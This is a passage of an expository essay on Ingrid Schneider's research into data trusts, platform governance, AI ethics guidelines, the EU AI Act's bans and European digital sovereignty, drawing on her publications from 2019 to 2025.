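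The writer Evgeny Morozov's model would put the readings into a public fund that all citizens own. Public bodies could use them in anonymised form, for example to plan diabetes clinics, and companies that built services on them would pay a share of their profits. Small firms would get the same access as large ones. But Schneider doubts that the patient could still refuse, or would even know what her readings were for. A licensing authority, for example, might want to know whether her blood sugar drops while she is driving. Morozov leaves open whether a city, a country or the EU would run the fund, and whether it could take over data that companies already hold.

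The third model comes from Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2009. She studied villages that had shared pastures and forests for generations without ruining them, and derived eight principles from how they did it. These include clear boundaries, rules that the users help to make, monitoring, and penalties that start small. In the app example, patients would form a cooperative, vote on whether the drug company may have the data, and decide how to spend the fee. They could bargain as a group, which neither Lanier nor Morozov offers them.

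Schneider's main doubt is about the boundaries of a data community, because it is unclear who belongs to it and whether the people who use the data should be members. Large cooperatives would also need elected representatives, and a few active members could decide for everyone. Using data does not deplete them, which removes the danger that most concerned Ostrom. But data can be copied, so a cooperative that makes one bad deal may permanently lose control of them.

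The last model came from biomedicine. David Winickoff, who studies science and law, had proposed that donors to a biobank, a store of tissue samples and medical records for research, should transfer their rights to a charitable trust. Schneider had given evidence to the Bundestag on biobanks in 2007 and published a chapter on German ones in 2008. In a trust, a trustee holds rights on behalf of others and must act in their interest. The patient would tell the trustee which uses she allowed, for instance university research but not use by insurers. The trustee would check each request against those instructions, and she could withdraw at any time. An ethics committee and a donors' council would oversee the trust's decisions.

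A data trustee relieves people of hundreds of small choices without taking the decision away from them. It also makes them dependent on the trustee, and Schneider asks who would oversee it. In 2019 she did not favour any one model. She regarded the models as ideal types that lawmakers could combine, and thought none of them was ready for use.

The essay is used in schools. In the worksheet *Daten-Treuhandschaft*, also from the bpb, pupils each study one model and explain it to the others. Schneider sat on the agency's scientific advisory board until 2018, so the worksheet is not quite independent evidence of the essay's influence.

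### Why not simply own the data?

By 2023 Schneider more clearly favoured data trusteeship. Her chapter *Digital sovereignty and governance in the data economy*, in a volume honouring the patent scholar Hanns Ullrich, is subtitled "data trusteeship instead of property rights on data". In it she examines proposals for a new intellectual property right in data, then compares the four models again.

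The company now controls the patient's readings because they are on its servers, and a property right in them might not strengthen her position. Lawmakers would have to decide who owns the readings. The patient produced them with her body, but the manufacturer built the sensor, the app company processed the signal, and a doctor may have set up the system. Giving the right to the company would confirm the power it already has, and if the patient received it, the company could make her sign it over as a condition of using the app.

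Schneider begins her argument with German civil law, which recognises ownership only of physical things. Data resemble a public good because one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. She argues that society needs clear rules on who may collect, see and use data, and that it can have such rules without making anyone the owner. The argument that patents encourage investment is also weak for data, because companies already collect enormous quantities without ownership rights.

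Ownership might even reduce privacy. Jentzsch (2018), in *Dateneigentum*, warns that people would disclose more and more to get a good deal, until those who refused came under pressure to join in. Car insurance discounts for drivers who agree to have their driving tracked show how this could happen. Sagstetter's *Digitaler Strukturwandel und Privatrecht* reports that most European legal scholars now oppose new rights in data. EU lawmakers have taken the same position. The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives people access to the data their connected devices produce and lets them pass it on, without making anyone the owner.

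### Can data trusts work?

Schneider set out her case for data trusts in August 2021, in a lecture series organised by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia. According to the association's *Verbraucherdatenschutz* (2022), the term "data trustee" has no clear definition and covers very different services. They range from personal information management systems, programs that store a user's preferences and answer consent requests automatically, to institutions that hold the data themselves and negotiate over access. Schneider includes both, and also wants them to exercise the user's legal rights, such as having data corrected or deleted.

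Funding is the most obvious problem for a data trustee. In her 2019 essay, Schneider cites criteria from German data protection authorities that require a trustee to be financially independent and stay out of the business of making money from data. Few patients would pay a trustee. If a drug company pays for access, the trustee earns more by granting it, and if the government pays, it gains influence over the trustee. Schneider lists funding and long-term independence among the unsolved questions.

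Schneider took part in a workshop on data trusteeship at the Berlin think tank interface in 2019. The think tank's *Regulierung für Datentreuhänder* recommends rules that depend on risk, including whether a trustee stores data centrally and whether people are obliged to use the trustee. It does not count how the trustee earns its money as a risk factor, and it would allow some models to do without strict neutrality. This would make it easier to start a trust, but would give up part of the independence that is the reason for having one.

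Companies have little reason to cooperate either, because a platform that can get users' consent through a banner gains nothing by talking to a trustee who might refuse. In *Designing Data Trusts*, Blankertz (2020) therefore wanted to stop companies from bypassing trustees. She also found that the law did not let people delegate their consent far enough to test the idea properly, and suggested closely supervised trials with temporary exemptions from the rules.

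Trustees can also face conflicts of interest, though supporters present trusts as good for everybody because people who feel safe will share more. *Can we trust trust-based data governance models* points out that a trustee may also have to consider the general interest, which can differ from what the individual wants. If a diabetes study needs a patient's readings and the patient would rather not share them, the trustee cannot serve both. Donors' councils help only if they have real power. Global Solutions Initiative's *Reclaiming data trusts*, which is sympathetic to the idea, acknowledges that a trust can be democratic, autocratic or plutocratic, depending on its design.

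In *Datenschutz*, a paper from the same lecture series, Pohle (2022) rejects trustees altogether as a means of protecting fundamental rights. He contrasts data protection as part of the rule of law with a "neoliberal" version that makes individuals responsible for protecting themselves. This criticism is strong against programs that click banners on the user's behalf, since they leave companies' practices unchanged, but weaker against Schneider. She wants strong state regulation in any case, and properly funded consumer associations and data protection authorities to represent individuals. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a foundation close to the Christian Democrats, likewise sees trustees as only one part of any solution.

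So far the results are modest. The Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung (2021), which is close to the Greens, noted that no approach had yet caught on. In November 2025, Kreutzer, Heimer and colleagues' study for the federal research ministry, *Datentreuhänder als Schlüssel zum Datenteilen* (2025), was still dealing with the obstacles to putting trustees into practice. Schneider herself put a question mark after "a promising model" in the title of her 2024 chapter on data trusts. Data trusts look most promising in medical research, where public money is available and the users are known institutions. It is much harder to see why an advertising platform would submit to one.

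EU law now regulates such services. The Commission proposed the Data Governance Act in November 2020, as part of a plan to make Europe the world's leading "data continent", according to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Daten teilen, aber wie*. Since September 2023 the act has required data intermediaries to register with a national authority and run the service through a separate legal entity. They may charge fees but may not use the data for their own purposes, and those that help individuals exercise their rights must act in those individuals' best interests. These rules come close to the neutrality Schneider asks for. In November 2025 the Commission proposed making registration voluntary and loosening the separation requirement to encourage more companies to enter the market.

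### Treatment data

Schneider joined the Central Ethics Commission of the German Medical Association in 2020. On 20 January 2023 she presented its statement on the use of treatment data for research to the association's board, and that December she spoke on the subject to the heads of the regional medical ethics committees. The statement is the work of the whole commission, so it may not reflect her views on every point.

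In June 2023 Schneider gave a lecture called "The Life and Death of Confidentiality" on the danger that patients could become more guarded with their doctors if researchers used their medical records without asking. Patients tell doctors things in confidence in order to be treated, but the records could also show researchers which treatments work. Asking every patient about every study is slow, and those who answer may differ from those who do not, which distorts the results.

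Under Germany's Health Data Use Act of 2024, data from a patient's electronic record can go to a public research data centre unless the patient opts out, and researchers apply to the centre for access. This arrangement is closer to Morozov's public fund than to Winickoff's trust, although the right to opt out addresses part of Schneider's criticism of the fund. The centre does not receive glucose readings that only the app company holds.

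## Platforms, AI rules and digital sovereignty, 2019 to 2026

A data trust could help people in Europe bargain over their data, but the companies they would bargain with are mostly American, so Schneider also studied what governments can do about platforms based abroad. In September 2019 she gave a keynote lecture in Italy on platform governance. In July 2020 she published a comparison of China, the United States, the EU and Mexico in *JeDEM*, an online journal on digital democracy.

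### Four models of platform governance

Schneider (2020), in *Democratic Governance of Digital Platforms and Artificial Intelligence?*, asks whether elected governments can control the largest platforms. She uses the political scientist Larry Diamond's definition of democracy, which consists of free elections, active citizens, human rights and the rule of law. She adds a premise from European legal thinking that basic rights also apply, at least indirectly, between citizens and companies. On this view, the state must protect people's rights against platforms as well as respect those rights itself. Readers who think rights restrain only governments will find much less to criticise in the American model.

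Schneider calls China's model authoritarian because the state and the platforms work closely together to watch citizens. Her main example is the social credit system, which she expected to give every citizen a score based on tax payments, court judgments, shopping and online comments. By the end of 2018 the authorities had stopped people from buying plane tickets 17.5 million times. But China never introduced a single national score, and the travel bans came from blacklists, mostly of people who had not obeyed court judgments. The surveillance of Uighurs in Xinjiang, which she also describes, supports her argument better.

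In the American model, the government hardly regulates platforms. Schneider traces their power to their stock market value, their billions of users, their control of phone software and internet search, and their habit of buying possible rivals. Google and Apple together supply the operating systems for almost 99 percent of smartphones. The government also benefits, because its intelligence agencies have used data the companies collected.

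The EU has proclaimed a "Third Way" that relies on law. Under the GDPR, its data protection law, authorities can fine a company up to 4 percent of its worldwide turnover. The Commission also ordered Apple to pay 13 billion euros in back taxes and fined Google about 8 billion euros in three competition cases. EU courts have since upheld most of these decisions, but in September 2024 they annulled the smallest of the Google fines.

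European rules can also change what companies do elsewhere, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the Brussels effect. The term also covers countries that copy EU laws. Schneider expected global platforms to apply the GDPR worldwide because they could not afford to leave the European market or run their business under several sets of rules. Carmakers had responded similarly when California tightened its emissions limits, because building every car to the stricter standard was cheaper than making two versions.

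Schneider describes Mexico's model as a hybrid, close to the United States in business and to Europe in data protection. Its 2017 law for public bodies follows the GDPR, but an older and weaker law governs companies. Platforms told the Mexican authorities that their legal seat was in California or the Netherlands, and some Mexican firms threatened to move their data centres to the United States if enforcement became too strict. The trade agreement between Mexico, the United States and Canada makes this hard to prevent, because it bars governments from requiring local data storage as a condition of doing business. Mexico's market is also too small for a threat of exclusion to sway a large platform.

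Schneider concludes that the EU has become a "regulatory superpower" and a reference for other countries, but leaves open whether anyone will succeed in taming the platforms. Her comparison somewhat favours Europe, because she judges China and the United States mainly by what their governments and companies do, and the EU more by what it wants to achieve. She notes, however, that the principles on AI were still only on paper.

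### The European model seen from abroad

The section on Mexico is based on interviews and observation in Mexico City in February and March 2020. The EU paid part of the cost through PRODIGEES, a staff exchange on digitalisation and sustainable development between research institutes in Europe and in emerging powers. Schneider had already written about the region in the 1980s.

She later held visiting posts in Rio de Janeiro in 2022, Stellenbosch in South Africa in 2024, and Jakarta and again Mexico City in 2025, according to the University of Hamburg. Her CV also lists a stay in New Delhi in early 2022, at the same time as the one in Rio, but early 2023 is more likely because she gave talks in India from January to March that year. In March 2023, she and Krishna Ravi Srinivas argued in the newspaper *The Hindu* that India had a chance to shape the rules for data.

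*Reclaiming Digital Sovereignty* (Schneider 2025), a policy paper for IE University in Madrid, describes how European-style data protection fared in four of these countries. About 160 countries now have data protection laws, and Schneider calls the GDPR a "global success story". The number alone does not show that the GDPR was the cause. Mexico's law for companies dates from 2010 and South Africa's from 2013, before the EU adopted the GDPR, although both countries could draw on older European rules.

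Enforcement is weaker than the laws suggest. Brazil's authority had issued seven sanctions by autumn 2024, mostly against public bodies, despite thousands of complaints. It has become bolder with technology companies, and in January 2025 it ordered a company co-founded by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to stop paying Brazilians in cryptocurrency for iris scans, after 400,000 people had taken part. South Africa's regulator settled 616 of the 895 complaints it received in 2022/23 and has fined government departments. But the law caps its fines at 10 million rand, roughly half a million euros, which would hardly deter a large platform.

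In 2020 Schneider described Mexico's data protection authority, the model's main institution there, as strong and autonomous. By February 2025 she was reporting its dissolution after a constitutional amendment, and a government ministry has since taken over its work. India passed a data protection act in 2023 with broad exemptions for the government. Critics there say it strengthens the state more than citizens.

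India also promotes a "Fourth Way" built on digital public infrastructure, such as payment systems that any bank or company can use. Brazil's payment system, Pix, works in a similar way. Schneider sees common ground between this approach and the EU's data-sharing laws, so she expects Europe to learn from it as well as to teach.

These cases made her more cautious about Europe as a model. In 2020 she had expected companies to extend European standards to everyone. In the 2025 paper she writes that platforms seem to exploit gaps in each country's law and operate differently from place to place. She calls the evidence anecdotal and asks for more research. If the evidence holds up, the Brussels effect works mainly through legislation, and a copied law protects people only as well as the local authority can enforce it. She also found that governments want to adapt EU rules to their own needs,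 and resent them when the EU appears to impose them.

### Ethics guidelines and medical AI

Before the EU had a law on AI, companies, governments and expert groups published ethics guidelines. Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena compared 84 of them in *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines* (2019) and saw agreement emerging on five principles, including transparency, fairness and privacy. Many readers saw such lists as a shared basis for rules.

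In *Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate* (2021), Catharina Rudschies, Schneider and Judith Simon examine where AI ethics guidelines differ. They sort the documents by author into public, private and expert groups, and find that the groups prioritize different principles. They conclude that ranking principles by frequency leaves out some that are contested but may still matter ethically. For example, if most government documents mentioned democracy and most company documents did not, a count of all documents would put democracy somewhere in the middle and hide the disagreement. The three also wrote a 2022 book chapter on how varied the guidelines and their authors are. The work was part of GOAL, a German project on "governance of and by algorithms".

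The finding is a good reason not to treat the most common principles as a minimum standard, but it doesn't show which of the contested principles should become law. Companies may also leave out a principle because it doesn't apply to their products.

In 2021 Schneider connected AI with her earlier field, biomedicine policy, in an article for a German journal of medical ethics. The article discussed the risk of discrimination when doctors use AI and ways to regulate it. An American case shows how such discrimination can arise unintentionally. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in 2019 that a widely used program had selected patients for extra care by predicting how much their treatment would cost. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program rated Black patients as healthier than they were. A rule against using race as an input would not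 have prevented this, because the program did not use race.

Even accurate predictions can do harm in insurance. In the 2020 article, Schneider warned that insurers could charge vulnerable people more if they knew each person's risk, which would undermine the principle that the healthy help to pay for the sick.

She and Rudschies later studied virtual assistants in telemedicine in the HIVAM project. They published a review of the ethical, legal and social questions in 2024 and contributed to a 2025 experiment with virtual agents that guide people through psychological self-help exercises.

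### How the EU came to ban some uses of AI

In 2025 Rudschies and Schneider published *The Long and Winding Road to Bans for Artificial Intelligence* in the journal *Digital Society*. It traces the bans from public pressure and early regulatory initiatives to the EU's AI Act, which classifies AI systems by risk and bans a few uses outright.

Banning any use of AI was controversial from the start. According to *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a leaked draft of the Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI contained a moratorium on facial recognition, which the Commission removed before publication. Schneider's *JeDEM* article from summer 2020 still mentions a possible ban on face recognition in public spaces. Civil rights groups campaigned for one under the name "Reclaim Your Face". In June 2021 the EU's data protection authorities also called for a general ban on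 AI that recognises people in public by their faces, voices or other features.

The Commission had presented its draft law that April. It contained four bans: two on manipulation, one on social scoring, and one, with exceptions, on police use of live facial recognition and similar methods of identification. According to *The E.U.'s Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), researchers wanted the ban on social scoring to cover companies, the ban on live identification to cover all public bodies, and emotion recognition to be prohibited. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to forbid live identification in public without exception. The member states' governments wanted to keep it for the police, and they reached a compromise with Parliament that December.

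| Practice | Commission's draft, 2021 | AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulating people or exploiting their vulnerabilities (two bans) | Banned if intended and likely to cause physical or psychological harm | Banned even if unintended, if likely to cause significant harm |
| Social scoring | Banned for public authorities | Banned for companies too |
| Live biometric identification by police in public | Banned, with exceptions | Banned, with exceptions |
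| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | Allowed under strict rules | Banned if based only on profiling or personality |
| Collecting faces in bulk from the internet or security cameras for a database | No ban | Banned |
| Recognising emotions | Mostly allowed if people are informed | Banned at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Inferring race, religion, sexual orientation and similar traits from biometric data | Mostly allowed if people are informed | Banned, with exceptions |

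Most of the new bans thus apply to both companies and public bodies, while the main defeats concern the police. Police may still identify people live when searching for kidnapping victims, preventing a terrorist attack or looking for suspects in serious crimes, normally with approval from a court or an independent authority. They may also search recorded video under looser conditions and use emotion recognition. The Act does not apply to military AI. Governments had a strong position in these disputes because the law could not pass without them and they regard national security as their own responsibility. Supporters of the exceptions also had a serious argument, since a complete ban would apply even when a camera could help find an abducted child.

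*First Analysis of the EU Artifical Intelligence Act* (2024), a French legal commentary, describes the eight bans as a display of the EU's political values, above all dignity and freedom, but argues that gaps undermine it. One gap is that the rule on live identification forbids the police to use such systems but does not forbid companies to develop them, as *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) points out. The Commission also cannot add new bans by itself, a power the researchers had considered especially important. It must review the list every year, but Parliament and the governments must agree to any change.

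Under Article 113 of the Act, the bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Companies that break them risk fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify the Act, chiefly by delaying the rules for high-risk systems, but it proposed no changes to the eight bans.

### Digital sovereignty and its critics

Digital sovereignty is the ability of a state, a union of states or their citizens to make their own decisions about digital infrastructure, data and rules. Pohle and Thiel (2020), in *Digital sovereignty*, note that the term is popular with both authoritarian and democratic governments and remains highly contested. China uses "cyber sovereignty" to justify keeping data inside a country's borders, while Schneider uses "sovereignty" to include individuals' control over their personal information.

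In *Reclaiming Digital Sovereignty*, Schneider argues that the EU needs allies to spread its rules because the size of its market is not enough. She wants it to aim for sovereignty shared with friendly countries rather than technological independence. Her reason is partly political. China has reined in its own technology companies, and if the EU fails to do the same by democratic means, she thinks people will conclude that only authoritarian states or the companies themselves can govern the digital economy.

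She first recommends that the EU appoint an ambassador for digital affairs, because several parts of the Commission and the diplomatic service pursue separate policies. She then wants the EU to combine these policies into one international strategy. She also wants to strengthen Global Gateway, the EU's plan to invest 300 billion euros in infrastructure abroad between 2021 and 2027. The plan competes with China's Digital Silk Road, which offers affordable networks but can leave countries in debt. Critics call Global Gateway largely aspirational and say it relies heavily on existing programmes.

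The remaining recommendations are to enforce EU law properly, form alliances with like-minded countries, and develop public digital infrastructure with the Global South. The other recommendations depend most on enforcement, since the EU can hardly recommend laws it does not apply itself. Many platforms have their European headquarters in Ireland, and Schneider notes that the Irish data protection authority took until 2022 or 2023 to impose substantial fines under the GDPR. She asks for enough qualified staff at the AI Office, the Commission department that oversees parts of the AI Act.

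A German-language chapter from 2025 covers the same rivalry and the Brussels effect in the Global South. A three-page contribution to a Körber-Stiftung volume, "Building a Non-Aligned Technologies Movement", marks 70 years since the Bandung conference, at which 29 Asian and African states met in 1955. Many of them later refused to join either side in the Cold War. Non-alignment in technology would mean that a country does not have to choose between American and Chinese systems. This would be hard for a country like South Africa, which by Schneider's account buys affordable hardware from China and depends on the United States for software.

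Critics often associate digital sovereignty with protectionism. *The Missing Manual*, an essay on the concept, lists the usual suspicions that governments want to build national champions, such as a French search engine, or will split the internet into separate national networks. American critics add that EU rules single out American companies. Five of the seven firms that the EU regulates as "gatekeepers" under its Digital Markets Act are American.

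Schneider does not directly answer the charge of protectionism, but two of her arguments bear on it. She points out that Japan, Australia, Britain and others are also regulating large platforms, which makes it less plausible that the aim is to shelter European companies. She also wants shared sovereignty with an open market, whereas a protectionist policy would keep foreign suppliers out. These arguments answer the charge well for rules on conduct, which foreign companies can obey and still sell in Europe, but less well for public procurement, which she wants governments to use to support technology that fits their values. The critics would have a point if officials took "European values" to mean European suppliers.

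Others object that Europe regulates an industry it does not have. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, former head of the European Central Bank, published a report on European competitiveness that called for more investment and simpler rules. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* describes streamlining the law as his main objective. The centre in Madrid that published Schneider's paper also issued *Securing Europe's Digital Future*, a policy brief based on another institute's work. The brief urges the EU to become indispensable in key technologies instead of only regulating.

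Schneider accepts that Europe is behind in AI, cloud computing and venture capital, and that some of the leaders seem impossible to catch. Citing Bradford, she argues that Europe's divided market and shortage of capital may explain the gap better than its laws do. Weaker rules could also reduce trust without producing any European competitors. She supports public investment if it comes with conditions that keep the money from strengthening the companies that already dominate AI, and suggests that in some sectors Europe should fund basic research instead of trying to catch the leaders.

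*Shaping the Digital Battleground*, the Center for the Governance of Change's March 2025 brief based on her paper, is more urgent. It accuses the second Trump administration of attacking EU digital laws under the pretext of free speech, and warns that the Commission's withdrawal of a planned directive on AI liability could damage its credibility. She still recommends alliances and enforcement. These can help the EU defend its rules, but they will not supply the chips and data centres that European companies buy or rent from abroad. Until Europe or its allies can supply them, an American government that dislikes an EU law can use this dependence to put pressure on the EU, however good its regulation is.

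Schneider's published work on AI deals with corporate and state power, fundamental rights, and discrimination. Neither the 2020 article nor the 2025 policy paper discusses the danger that people could lose control of advanced AI systems. The AI Act partly covers this danger in its rules for general-purpose models, which legislators added late in the negotiations. Developers of the most capable models must assess "systemic risks", which according to the Act's preamble include problems of human control.

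In July 2026 the University of Hamburg still listed Schneider as a professor at the Department of Informatics. The latest talks on her staff page are from September 2025. She spoke at a conference in Hyderabad about digital sovereignty in the EU and India, and at one in Antwerp about how copyright, competition and data protection law could support journalism.
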